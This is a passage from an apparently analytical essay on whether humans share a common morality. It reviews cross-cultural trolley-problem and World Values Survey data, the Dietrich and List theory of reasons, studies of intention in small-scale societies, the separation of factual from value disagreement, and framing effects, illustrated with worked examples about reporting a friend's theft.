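The same website also offered three versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, someone diverts the trolley away from five people onto a side track, where it kills one. In Footbridge, someone pushes a man into the trolley's path to stop it. Loop is like Switch, except that the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five people if the one person's body didn't stop it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, report the answers of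 70,000 people.

| Version | Would sacrifice one to save five (average of 42 countries) |
|---|---|
| Switch | 81% |
| Loop | 72% |
| Footbridge | 51% |

In all 42 countries, people were most willing to make the sacrifice in Switch, less willing in Loop and least willing in Footbridge. The gap between Switch and Loop was small and seemed similar across countries, while the gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and varied more widely. Awad and colleagues conclude that the order probably comes from basic features of human thinking, and that culture affects how willing people are to make the sacrifice at all. People in China and Japan, for example, were much less willing than Americans.

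They link this willingness to relational mobility, how easily people in a society can find new friends and partners. Across the 23 countries with data on relational mobility, its correlation with willingness was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. Other experiments have found that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person to save five, so holding that view may be safer where friends are easy to replace. If so, part of the difference between countries may come from the social consequences of giving an answer rather than from how people weigh lives.

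The players were not typical of their countries. Among those who gave details about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. This may help explain why half of them would push the man, when most people in older studies would not. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* also reports high acceptance among a farming population in Nicaragua, so it isn't confined to internet users.

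The shared order is the best evidence in this field for a common moral structure, because it concerns verdicts on fully described cases and doesn't depend on what anyone means by "benevolence". But it covers only three cases. The share of people who would push the man averages 51% and varies widely between countries, so most people would push him in some countries and most would refuse in others. A criterion that compares verdicts would count those majorities as different.

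### Are values drifting apart?

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that national averages moved further apart on 27 of 40 World Values Survey questions between 1981 and 2022. The data covered 406,185 respondents in 76 countries. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. One might expect views on such questions to stay close if people shared a ranking of values because human groups all have the same needs.

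| | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in children | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Most of the divergence is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighboring countries have grown more alike, and the worldwide divergence has slowed in recent years. Jackson and Medvedev checked that the result wasn't due to new countries joining the survey, partly by repeating the analysis with 33 countries that took part in all three decades from the 1990s to the 2010s. They caution that a different set of questions might give a different result. Many of their questions were about sex, family and religion, on which Western opinion has changed unusually fast.

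Jackson and Medvedev's finding doesn't contradict Schwartz and Bardi's. An Australian and a Pakistani can both keep ranking benevolence first while one comes to see divorce as kind to an unhappy couple and the other still sees it as harmful to the couple's families. They may disagree about what kindness requires, or only about how divorce affects the people involved. Neither survey included questions that would distinguish these possibilities.

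## Do agents share a morality if they respond to the same reasons?

Ana and Cara have agreed about every theft by a friend, although Ana cares about loyalty and Cara only reads the company's list. Ana and Ben often disagree, but both think that preventing harm is a reason to report a friend and that loyalty is a reason to keep quiet. If people's reasons matter more than their conclusions, Ana has more in common with Ben than with Cara.

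Under the reasons criterion, two agents run the same moral computation if the same features of situations count for or against an action for both of them, in real and imagined cases. Ana and Ben meet this criterion, but Ana and Cara don't, even if the company's list matches all of Ana's verdicts. Cara follows the list, so editing it would change her verdicts but not Ana's.

This criterion is looser than requiring a shared structure, because it doesn't say how the features must combine. Suppose another colleague, Eli, reports a friend whenever the harm is above 4, unless the loyalty he owes is above 5. He doesn't use Ana's formula, but for both of them harm counts in favor of reporting and loyalty counts against it.

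### Two parts of a moral theory

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) make the idea of a reason precise by dividing a moral theory into an account of which properties matter and an account of how they matter.

A context is a situation in which someone must choose between options. Some of an option's properties in that context belong to the option itself, such as a meal being vegetarian, and others depend on the alternatives. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest never takes the biggest piece of cake. She may take a medium piece if there is a bigger one, but not if the only other piece is smaller. Her choices depend on the property "biggest on offer", so no fixed ranking of the pieces explains them.

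A function, *N*, then picks out the properties that matter in each context. *N*(*x*, *K*) is the set of those properties that option *x* has in *K*. Finally, a weighing relation, ⊵, compares sets of properties, so that *S* ⊵ *T* means that *S* outweighs *T* or ties with it. The theory's verdicts follow from a single rule:

*x* is permissible in *K* if *N*(*x*, *K*) ⊵ *N*(*y*, *K*) for every available option *y*.

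Here are Ana, Ben and Cara in these terms, where *h* is the harm prevented and *l* is the loyalty owed:

| | What matters about reporting | Reporting outweighs keeping quiet if |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | it prevents harm *h* and betrays loyalty *l* | 2*h* > *l* |
| Ben | it prevents harm *h* and betrays loyalty *l* | *h* > 2*l* |
| Cara | whether the list says "report" | it does |

The reasons criterion requires two agents to have the same *N* and weighing relations that agree about which properties count for an act and which count against it. Ana and Ben have the same *N* but different weighing relations. Cara has a different *N*, but if her list is complete, she and Ana permit exactly the same acts.

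Dietrich and List conclude, as Portmore does, that a theory's verdicts don't determine its reasons. This makes it harder to check whether two agents respond to the same reasons than whether they reach the same verdicts. If Cara's list is complete, varying the harm and the loyalty will change her verdicts exactly as it changes Ana's. To tell them apart, we have to change something about how Cara decides, or ask her.

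### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers usually test whether a feature affects moral judgments by writing two versions of a story that differ only in that feature and seeing whether people judge them differently. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) describes how the psychologists Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe used this method in 2011 to compare intentional and accidental acts. Intention seemed to affect how people judged harmful acts, but hardly affected how they judged disgusting ones. People thought that accidentally poisoning a coworker's coffee was much less wrong than doing so on purpose, but that accidentally washing one's mouth out with urine was only slightly less wrong than doing it deliberately.

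That conclusion may have been premature. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, report that intention matters equally for harmful and disgusting acts when the stories give matching information about it. They found this even in Iran, where purity is an especially important moral concern. The earlier comparison may have changed more than one feature at once.

A careful experiment can also mislead if it uses only one story. Suppose we test whether loyalty counts for Ana and Ben by replacing a friend, to whom each owes a loyalty of 3, with a brother, to whom each owes 6.

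| Harm | Loyalty | Ana's score and verdict | Ben's score and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1, report | −4, keep quiet |
| 2 | 6 | −2, keep quiet | −10, keep quiet |
| 10 | 3 | 17, report | 4, report |
| 10 | 6 | 14, report | −2, keep quiet |

Loyalty seems to count as a reason only for Ana when a theft is minor, and only for Ben when it is serious. Rating how wrong an act is would reveal more than choosing between two verdicts, because a rating can change even when the verdict doesn't.

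A feature can also influence people's moral judgments even if they don't consider it a reason. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away. *Evaluating the morality of actions found to be culturally universal* (2022) summarizes a study by Bence Bago and more than 260 co-authors, which found that people in Eastern, Southern and Western countries all object more to killing one person to save five when the killer uses muscular force. Few people would say that distance or muscular force makes an act better or worse. A criterion that counts every influence compares people's biases along with their reasons, while one that counts only the influences they endorse requires us to know what they would endorse on reflection.

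### Do intentions count everywhere?

Intention may well be a reason that counts in some societies but not in others. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small and traditional, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine.

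Each person heard four stories, in which someone took another person's bag, hit someone, poisoned a village's water or ate a forbidden food. One act was deliberate and another was an accident. The other two stories left out the character's intention but included a motive either to do the act or to avoid it. People rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the character's reputation. Intentions and motives had similar effects, so Barrett and colleagues combined them into "high intent" and "low intent".

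Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a more severe rating by about 5. The multiplier was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for the forbidden food. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa Island in Fiji, and the Hadza of Tanzania gave it little or no weight in the theft and poisoning stories.

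In a second set of stories, a man always hit someone on purpose, but sometimes had an excuse. Acting in self-defense, or needing to get past the victim to put out a fire, greatly reduced the blame in every society where the researchers told these stories, including Yasawa. Mental illness, or a mistaken belief that he was stopping a fight, largely excused him in Los Angeles but not in Yasawa. A sincere belief that hitting weak people was good for them did not excuse him in any of these societies.

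Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere take some account of an agent's reasons for acting, but that no universal rule says which reasons excuse which acts. The evidence that intention doesn't count at all in some places is weaker. Each society had about 32 participants, so roughly 16 heard the high-intent version of each story and 16 the low-intent version, and the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But Yasawans' acceptance of self-defense doesn't show that they consider people's mental states, since anyone can see that a man is under attack.

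Later work suggests that Yasawans can take intentions into account but often don't. In 2019 Rita McNamara and colleagues found that indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. Prompting people to focus on thoughts affected the Yasawans' judgments more than the other groups', perhaps because Yasawans don't usually focus on thoughts when they judge an act.

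In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues reanalyzed the ten-society data and found that people gave less weight to intention where family ties organize more of life, for instance through clans and cousin marriage. One proposed explanation is that working out who means well is less useful to people who can't choose their partners. The pattern was strongest for theft and absent or very weak for forbidden foods. But the sample has only ten societies, including Los Angeles and a Fijian village, and many other differences between them could produce the same result.

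Curtin and colleagues also searched ethnographies of 146 societies for strict liability, the practice of punishing or demanding compensation for harm whether or not anyone intended it. The ethnographies had enough information on only 38 societies, and 16 of those clearly had such rules. Most of the cases involved a death. Among the Nivkh of eastern Siberia, for example, a clan had to avenge even an accidental killing.

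In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) deny that whole societies ignore intention. Americans also ignore it when they judge someone for breaking a speed limit, and American courts make the owner of a wild animal pay for the damage it does, however careful the owner was. Astuti and Bloch (2015) report in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that people in Madagascar believe incest brings catastrophe on the community even if the couple didn't know they were related. But the same people distinguish carefully between breaking a neighbor's bucket by accident and on purpose.

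Barrett and Saxe think that most of the variation is between situations, not between societies. They point out that in the 2016 data, societies differed about twice as much in how they judged each story as in how much they cared about intention. But the first figure measures how harshly a society judged theft or poisoning, whether or not the act was deliberate. The estimated variance in how much intention mattered in particular stories was 0.23, compared with 0.26 for the general difference between societies. The data therefore support both descriptions about equally.

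Kupfer and colleagues interpret the differences as adjustments to a mental mechanism that all humans share, which makes people consider intentions when doing so is beneficial on balance. They may be right that the mechanism is shared, but if Yasawans could excuse a poisoning because it was accidental and don't, the fact that it was accidental is not a reason for them in that case. Yasawans and Angelenos would therefore not share a morality if the criterion required the same features to count in every case, though nearly everybody would share one if a feature only had to count somewhere.

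### Reasons that change sides

The Malagasy count intention when somebody breaks a bucket and seem to ignore it when somebody commits incest. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, think that any reason can vary like this from case to case. For example, an act's illegality is usually a reason against it, but it can be a reason in favor if the law is unjust and breaking it is a form of protest. In 1930, W. D. Ross took the less radical view that certain considerations, such as having made a promise, always count in the same direction, although others may outweigh them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he doubted only that we could find exceptionless principles about what to do overall.

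Dietrich and List express the disagreement in terms of the weighing relation. A theory is atomistic if adding the same property to two options never changes which of them outweighs the other, and holistic if it can. Suppose one joke gives the audience pleasure and another doesn't. The first seems better. Now suppose both jokes humiliate somebody in the room. Many people would think the audience's pleasure makes the first joke worse.

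If Dancy is right, "pleasure counts in favor" doesn't describe even one person's morality, so it can't be what two people share. One reply is that more basic reasons always count the same way. Illegality may matter only because it affects fairness, and fairness may always count in favor. Another reply is that particularism may be true of some considerations and false of others (Garrett Cullity discusses this position in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*). An animal's suffering, for example, seems always to count against causing it.

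The criterion can still apply if no reason always counts the same way, as long as we compare people case by case. Two people may both count pleasure in favor of a harmless joke and against a cruel one. But we would then learn much less from each experiment, because a feature that counts in favor of an act in one story might count against an act in the next.

### A pattern that outsiders can't see

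John McDowell argued in 1981 that the things a moral word describes may share no feature that an outsider could recognize. Mocking a stammer, forgetting a birthday on purpose and keeping a dog on a short chain are all cruel, but look quite different. Someone who didn't understand why cruelty matters could memorize many examples and still not know whether the next act was cruel. If so, a researcher who lists features such as "physical injury" in advance may miss the reasons people are responding to.

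In 2000 Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that children learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts much as everyone else does. They argued that this would be a miracle unless the acts shared a pattern. McDowell's defenders can answer that the pattern lies in people's reactions, and that children extend the word as their parents do because the same things strike them as cruel.

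If moral judgment is a computation, these reactions must follow some procedure, even if nobody can state it in ordinary words. McDowell's argument makes it harder to discover whether two people share that procedure, though it doesn't show that there is no fact about whether they do. The difficulty is that the best evidence that two people respond to the same reasons may be that they keep agreeing about new cases, and such agreement can't distinguish Ana from Cara.

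### Harm, or harm to kin?

Whether two agents respond to the same reasons depends on how specifically we describe those reasons. Suppose Ana counts harm to anyone as a reason against an act, while Ema counts only harm to relatives. If we call their reason "harm" and test them only with stories about families, they will appear to share it. If we separate "harm to kin" from "harm to strangers", they share only the first. Hardly anybody shares a reason as specific as "harm to Ema's brother", while almost everybody might share one as broad as "what custom requires".

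Suppose that guests in one country honor the host by finishing their food, and in another by leaving some. We could say that different properties matter in the two countries, or that politeness matters in both. Dietrich and List prove that a coarse description like the second is always available. Whenever a theory makes different properties matter in different contexts, another theory gives the same verdicts with one set of properties that matters everywhere. However, some of these properties, like politeness, depend on the context.

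We can't avoid the problem by allowing only properties that belong to the options themselves. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says in discussing Dietrich and List's work, people care whether taking a biscuit would be polite, and politeness isn't a property of the biscuit. But if we allow every property, we can explain any verdict by citing the property of being this option in this context. Dietrich and List suggest admitting only properties that are natural, simple or salient to human beings. Relying on salience may be risky for a defender of the unity claim, since it assumes that the same things are salient to everyone.

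A better approach is to describe each person's reason by the details that affect their judgment. If replacing a relative with a stranger doesn't change how Ana judges a harm, kinship isn't part of her reason, and "harm" describes it well enough. The replacement does change Ema's judgment, so the description of her reason should include kinship.

People's judgments can't settle every case, though. Dietrich and List describe ethical egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own interests, in two ways. On the first, the property that matters is "benefits Ana" when Ana chooses and "benefits Ben" when Ben does. On the second, the same property, "benefits the person choosing", matters for everyone. Both descriptions imply that Ana should benefit herself and Ben should benefit himself, so an egoist's judgments about what people should do fit each equally well. Whether two egoists act for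 the same reason therefore depends on which description we choose.

The level of description also matters for the story about the poisoned water. In Live Science's *Right or Wrong?*, Barrett recalls participants saying that people shouldn't be so careless, even by accident. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put any substance in a shared supply. Perhaps they excuse reasonable mistakes, as Angelenos do, but don't regard this mistake as reasonable. We can't tell from these stories, because they didn't vary how careful the man had been. If Yasawans judged him less harshly when he had first tested the powder on his own drinking water, then they too would be taking care into account, and part of their disagreement with Angelenos might be about how dangerous it is to put things in wells.

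## Can a difference in factual belief be separated from a difference in values?

To find out how much of the disagreement about the poisoned water is factual, the obvious method is to correct everyone's beliefs about the danger and see how much they still disagree. Any disagreement that would remain without errors of fact or reasoning is a difference in values.

Ana and Ben can agree after a factual correction and still have different values. Ana puts the harm at 5 and Ben puts it at 2. If Ben accepts Ana's figure, his score rises from −4 to 5 − 2 × 3 = −1, so he still keeps quiet. But suppose an auditor convinces them both that the harm is 7. Ana's score is now 2 × 7 − 3 = 11 and Ben's is 7 − 6 = 1, so both report the friend. Someone who saw only this correction might conclude that they had disagreed only about the facts. But their weights haven't changed, and Ana would report a theft with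 a harm of 4 while Ben would not. One agreement after correction is therefore weak evidence of shared values, though a disagreement is much better evidence of different values if the correction was complete and both of them reasoned correctly.

It can also be impossible to say how much of a disagreement is about the facts. Ana's score is 11 points higher than Ben's. If Ben adopts her belief and then her weights, the belief adds 3 points and the weights add 8. If he adopts her weights first, they add 5 points and the belief adds 6. The split depends on the order because the formula multiplies the harm by its weight, so a false belief about harm makes more difference to someone who cares more about harm.

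### The same act with a different meaning

The psychologist Karl Duncker argued in 1939 that moral codes differ less than they seem, because people in different societies are often judging different acts under the same name. One of his examples was lending money at interest. People condemned it when most borrowers were poor and needed the money to live on, and came to accept it when borrowers were typically merchants who expected a profit. Duncker thought that if we compared only acts that had the same meaning for the people involved, much of the variation would disappear.

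Duncker's claim that two societies judge an act differently only when they give it different meanings is hard to test, because "meaning" can be defined narrowly or broadly. If it covers only beliefs about such things as who gets hurt, the claim could turn out to be false. If it also covers whether people see an act as shameful or generous, societies that judge an act differently will always give it different meanings, and the claim is true by definition.

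The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes how the philosopher Richard Brandt went to the Hopi people of the American Southwest to look for disagreements that factual beliefs couldn't explain. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and an informant told Brandt that nobody objected. The Hopi he interviewed didn't believe that animals feel no pain, or that animals are rewarded in an afterlife for what they suffer. Brandt found no other belief that would account for their attitude, and concluded in 1954 that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude". He ruled out the obvious candidates, though he may have failed to ask about the belief that mattered.

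In 1997, Michele Moody-Adams used Duncker's idea against Brandt, arguing that every practice takes its meaning from its own culture, so we can't be certain that people from two cultures are talking about the same thing when they seem to disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably replies that careful observation and interviews can justify confidence, and that if they can't, nobody, including defenders of the unity claim, can use anthropological evidence to show that cultures agree.

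In 2008 John Doris and Alexandra Plakias defended Brandt's conclusion with a case from the United States. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had studied the "culture of honor" among white southerners, in which a man who ignores an insult loses his reputation for strength. Nisbett and Cohen wrote to hundreds of employers as a job applicant with a criminal record. In one version of the letter, the applicant had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but no more sympathetic to the thief. All the employers who read about the killing had the same account of it, so Doris and Plakias think the northern and southern employers differed in their attitudes to violence.

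The employers may still have disagreed about facts that the letter left out. Nisbett and Cohen trace the culture of honor to herding regions with easily stolen animals and little law enforcement. In such a place, a man who lets an insult pass may invite further attacks. If southern employers thought this was still true, they could excuse the killer more readily without valuing life less.

Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser objected for a different reason. They thought the evidence showed only that northerners disapprove of such violence more strongly, which would be a difference in weights. They preferred a study of rural Maya in Chiapas, Mexico, who judged harmful actions no worse than failures to act that caused the same harm. Maya in a nearby city and Western internet users judged the actions considerably worse. This is a stronger example because the harm is the same in both cases, so it is hard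 to think of a factual belief that would explain the disagreement.

### Asking people to suppose different facts

Researchers can test whether a factual belief affects a moral judgment by asking people to suppose that the facts are different. In 1991 the psychologist Cecilia Wainryb asked children and young adults about acts such as a father spanking his son for misbehaving. She then asked them to suppose that they were wrong about a relevant fact, such as whether spanking helps children learn. Participants generally changed their moral judgments to fit the supposed facts. In a later study, she found that people were more tolerant of another culture's practices when the practices rested on different factual beliefs than when they rested on different moral beliefs.

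The same method would reveal more about Ana and Ben than a single correction does. If we ask each of them to suppose that the harm is 1, then 2, and so on up to 10, Ana will start to report at 2 and Ben at 7. Their beliefs about the actual theft no longer matter, so the gap must come from their weights. Dixon and Moore (1990), in *The Development of Perspective Taking*, treat what information someone has and how that person weighs it as separate things that children have to learn about other people.

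Psychologists disagree about how far differences in factual belief can explain moral differences between cultures. In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues reported that Brahmins in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar thought it a very serious wrong for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. People in Chicago saw nothing wrong with it. Elliot Turiel and colleagues replied that the Brahmins believed such an act could endanger the father's soul. If so, they condemned the son for harming his father, and Americans with the same belief might condemn him too. Shweder didn't accept that all moral rules can be reduced to preventing harm.

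In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told 360 people in Brazil and Philadelphia stories about acts meant to harm no one, such as a family eating its pet dog after a car had killed it. Many participants, especially poorer ones, condemned the acts. Some insisted that somebody had been harmed, but the differences between groups remained when the researchers excluded those participants, which supports Shweder. Kurt Gray and other psychologists have since argued that people sense harm in such acts even when the story says there is none. If so, the researchers did not give everyone the same beliefs about harm.

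A belief about what happens to a dead man's soul looks like a factual belief. To test the role of religious beliefs, Larry Nucci and Turiel asked devout Christian and Jewish children to suppose that God had made no rule about an act. Nearly all the Amish-Mennonite children said it would then be all right to work on Sunday, but most said it would still be wrong to hit someone. Their objection to working on Sunday therefore depended on a belief about God's commands, while their objection to hitting mostly didn't.

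Other religious beliefs are harder to classify. "God forbids this" sounds like a factual belief, and "we ought to obey God" sounds like a value. But some believers would say that a being we had no duty to obey wouldn't be God, so they can't accept the first claim while suspending judgment on the second. People also have no agreed way to correct a mistake about what God wants. Yudkowsky lists the belief that God's commands settle the matter among Bob's possible errors, but a researcher would have to determine whether God exists before treating that belief as an error.

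### Economists and the minimum wage

The experiments ask people to imagine different facts. Researchers can also measure people's actual beliefs and values and see which better predicts their opinions. Economists are good subjects because they can put numbers on their beliefs. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists usually disagree about policy because they make different predictions, not because they want different things.

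Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested this with 65 specialists in labor economics and 69 in public economics from 40 leading American universities. The economists rated policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favor) and estimated relevant quantities, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy. They also answered four questions about their values, including how they would trade off equality against efficiency.

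Economists' opinions about policy were more closely related to their values than to their estimates. The median correlation between policy opinions and values was 0.53 for labor economists and 0.35 for public economists. The median correlation between policy opinions and estimates was 0.18 and 0.13, respectively, and it was hardly higher for estimates that economic theory connects with the policy. But the relative strength of these relationships varied a great deal between proposals. The table shows how much of the variation in opinion on three proposals can be predicted from an estimate, from values, and from both together.

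| Proposal | Relevant estimate | Estimate alone | Values alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | teenage jobs lost | 2.5% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| End affirmative action | share of the pay gap between men and women due to discrimination | 19.7% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Have states, not local districts, fund schools | effect on test scores | 23.7% | 11.0% | 26.6% |

Friedman seems to have been wrong about the minimum wage, because the researchers could infer almost nothing about an economist's opinion of it from the estimated job losses. He was closer to the truth about school funding.

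On their own, economists' estimates of how much of the pay gap is due to discrimination predict 19.7% of the variation in their views on affirmative action, and their values predict 28.4%. Together the two predict 36.3%, less than their 48.1% sum, because economists with more left-wing values also tended to attribute more of the gap to discrimination. We can't tell from the survey whether to attribute this overlap to factual beliefs or to values.

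Fuchs and colleagues note that the questions about values may partly measure factual beliefs. Someone who thinks redistribution does great damage to the economy may say for that reason that she prefers efficiency to equality. Fuchs and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, but admit that they can't easily test it. They also acknowledge that economists interpreted some of the factual questions differently, which would make the economists' estimates look less important than they are. The comparison was also uneven because the measure of values combined four answers, while an estimate was often a single number. The survey is therefore good evidence that values matter, but weaker evidence that factual beliefs matter little.

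### Simulating an informed public

Most people know much less about policy than economists do. Political scientists have tried to calculate what the public would think if it were better informed. In 1996, Larry Bartels did this for American presidential elections, and Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, did it for policy questions in surveys from 1988 and 1992.

*The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) explains how to estimate what a public would think if it were fully informed but otherwise unchanged. A survey collects people's political opinions, their personal details and their answers to a short test, with questions such as which party controls Congress. A statistical model then estimates how opinions vary with test scores among people who are otherwise similar. Suppose that among retired teachers in small towns, 40% of those with low scores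 support a tax, but 60% of those with perfect scores do. The model would give every retired teacher in a small town a 60% chance of supporting it. Repeating this for every kind of person and averaging the results gives the estimate for the whole public.

In Althaus's later work, this changed the average person's probability of holding an opinion by 12.8 percentage points. Some of these changes canceled out, so overall support for a policy moved by 6.5 points on average. Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to a UK survey of 2,194 people about the 2016 vote on leaving the European Union. Support for staying rose from 49.4% to 54.5%. That could have reversed the result, but the country would have remained almost as divided.

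The remaining division isn't purely a difference in values, because the test covers only general political knowledge. A person can know who leads each party and still be wrong about how leaving the European Union would affect wages. People who follow politics may also differ from those who don't in ways the model leaves out, so some of the apparent effect of knowledge may have another cause.

The model also depends on a decision about what to hold constant. Althaus held people's party, religion, income and many other characteristics constant. Ahlstrom-Vij says that a model with no such characteristics would reveal little about what any particular person would think, but if researchers held all of a person's attitudes constant, information couldn't change anything. He would not hold authoritarian tendencies constant, although they predict political opinions well, because knowledge may affect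 how they develop. Before measuring the effect of information, the researcher therefore has to decide which characteristics are part of a person and which are open to correction. Yudkowsky faced the same choice over Bob's religious upbringing.

McMurray (2025), in *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?*, uses turnout as indirect evidence of whether voters share goals. If they mostly do, a poorly informed person can abstain and let better-informed people decide, but if their interests conflict, abstaining only helps the other side. McMurray finds that Americans with better-informed peers vote less often, and concludes that voters behave as if they share underlying goals despite their differences. But this is evidence about whom people trust, and they may trust their peers without sharing any goals with the rest of the country.

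### When values shape the facts

All these methods are harder to apply when people's moral judgments shape their factual beliefs, as they often seem to. Liu and Ditto (2013) argue in *What Dilemma?* that people settle moral conflicts by adjusting their beliefs about an act's consequences to match their feelings about the act itself. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe the evidence in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. In a survey of more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching teenagers about condoms, the more immoral people thought a policy was in itself, the fewer benefits and more drawbacks they expected from it. People who thought it was wrong to push the man in the footbridge case also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley.

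These people might have based their moral views on the consequences they expected. To rule this out, Liu and Ditto gave participants an essay that argued either that capital punishment is moral in itself or that it is immoral in itself, without mentioning its effects. The essays changed participants' moral views and their beliefs about whether executions prevent crime and how often innocent people are executed. So at least part of the influence runs from values to factual beliefs.

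Ben may have done something similar. Suppose he has seen the same evidence as Ana, which points to a harm of 5, but can't bring himself to think so badly of a friend. He subtracts one point of harm for each of the three points of loyalty he owes, so he believes the harm is 2 and his score is 2 − 2 × 3 = −4. Another colleague, Finn, accepts that the harm is 5 but gives loyalty a weight of 3, so his score is also 5 − 3 × 3 = −4. Ben and Finn will agree about every theft, because subtracting loyalty from the harm has the same effect as giving it more weight. Only the auditor's report can reveal the difference between them. If it convinces Ben that the harm is 5, his score rises to −1, while Finn's stays at −4. If Ben finds a reason to reject the report, as people in his position often do, we can't tell from his verdicts whether he has a false belief or gives loyalty more weight.

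Ben may not even regard this as a mistake. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2021), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, found in three studies that people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for a belief that the evidence doesn't support, such as the belief that a friend is innocent of a crime. Ben's estimate is still a factual error, but correcting it may mean overruling the value he places on giving his friends the benefit of the doubt.

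Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that factual ignorance explains very little of the disagreement that matters. Richard Boyd had claimed that nearly all ordinary moral disagreement would disappear if people agreed on the facts. Smyth replies that the facts people cite are often excuses for conclusions they have already reached. Someone who is disgusted by cockroaches may say we should exterminate them because they spread disease, but would probably feel the same even if they didn't. Similarly, Smyth thinks most people would keep their opinion of capital punishment if they turned out to be wrong about whether it deters murder.

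Smyth is probably right about many people, but not all. In Gallup polls from the 1980s and early 1990s, about three quarters of Americans supported the death penalty, and about half said they would support it even if it didn't deter murder. So deterrence seemed to matter to roughly a third of the supporters. Answers to hypothetical questions aren't always reliable, but these suggest that the importance of facts varies from person to person as well as from issue to issue.

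Some words make it difficult to state the facts separately from the values. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate an act. Defining cruelty as causing suffering without a good reason does not isolate the factual part, because what counts as a good reason is itself a moral question. Brandt avoided this difficulty by asking the Hopi whether birds feel pain, not whether the children were cruel.

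That solution doesn't always work. Smyth argues that "human" and "person" are often moral words that look like factual ones. In the twelfth century, the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be human. He was addressing Jews directly, so he can't have thought that they lacked human intelligence. He doubted it because they denied that Jesus was the son of God, and he was right about that. His mistake was moral, although he expressed it as if it were a fact about what Jews are. Similarly, Bob and Sally could agree about a fetus's heartbeat, its brain activity and whether it feels pain, and still disagree about whether it is a person. Yudkowsky counts confusion about what a person is among the errors that could distort Bob's view of abortion, but if Smyth is right, disagreeing about what counts as a person may itself be a difference in values.

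## What remains of moral judgment once framing and order effects are removed?

A person's moral verdict can change even when they learn nothing new. In a framing effect, the verdict changes when the same facts are worded differently. In an order effect, the verdict on a case depends on which cases the person judged before it. Suppose Ana's boss asks whether she would report her friend to protect a victim, and she says yes. If he had asked whether she would betray her friend to protect a victim, she would have said no. To compare her morality with another person's, we first have to know which answer to use.

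### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between program A, which would save 200 people, and program B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between program C, under which 400 people would die, and program D, which had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Programs A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D. But 72% of the first group chose A, and only 22% of the second group chose C.

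*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative wordings. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the groups' answers differed on average by half a standard deviation. With a difference of that size, a random person who saw the more favorable wording would rate an option higher than a random person who saw the other about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

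The true effect is probably smaller, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. When McDonald and colleagues adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing, the difference fell to 0.22 standard deviations, which lowers the 64% to about 56%. Also, more than four fifths of their results came from the disease problem or close variations on it. Their estimate is therefore good evidence about choices between a safe and a risky way to save lives, but weaker evidence about moral judgment in general.

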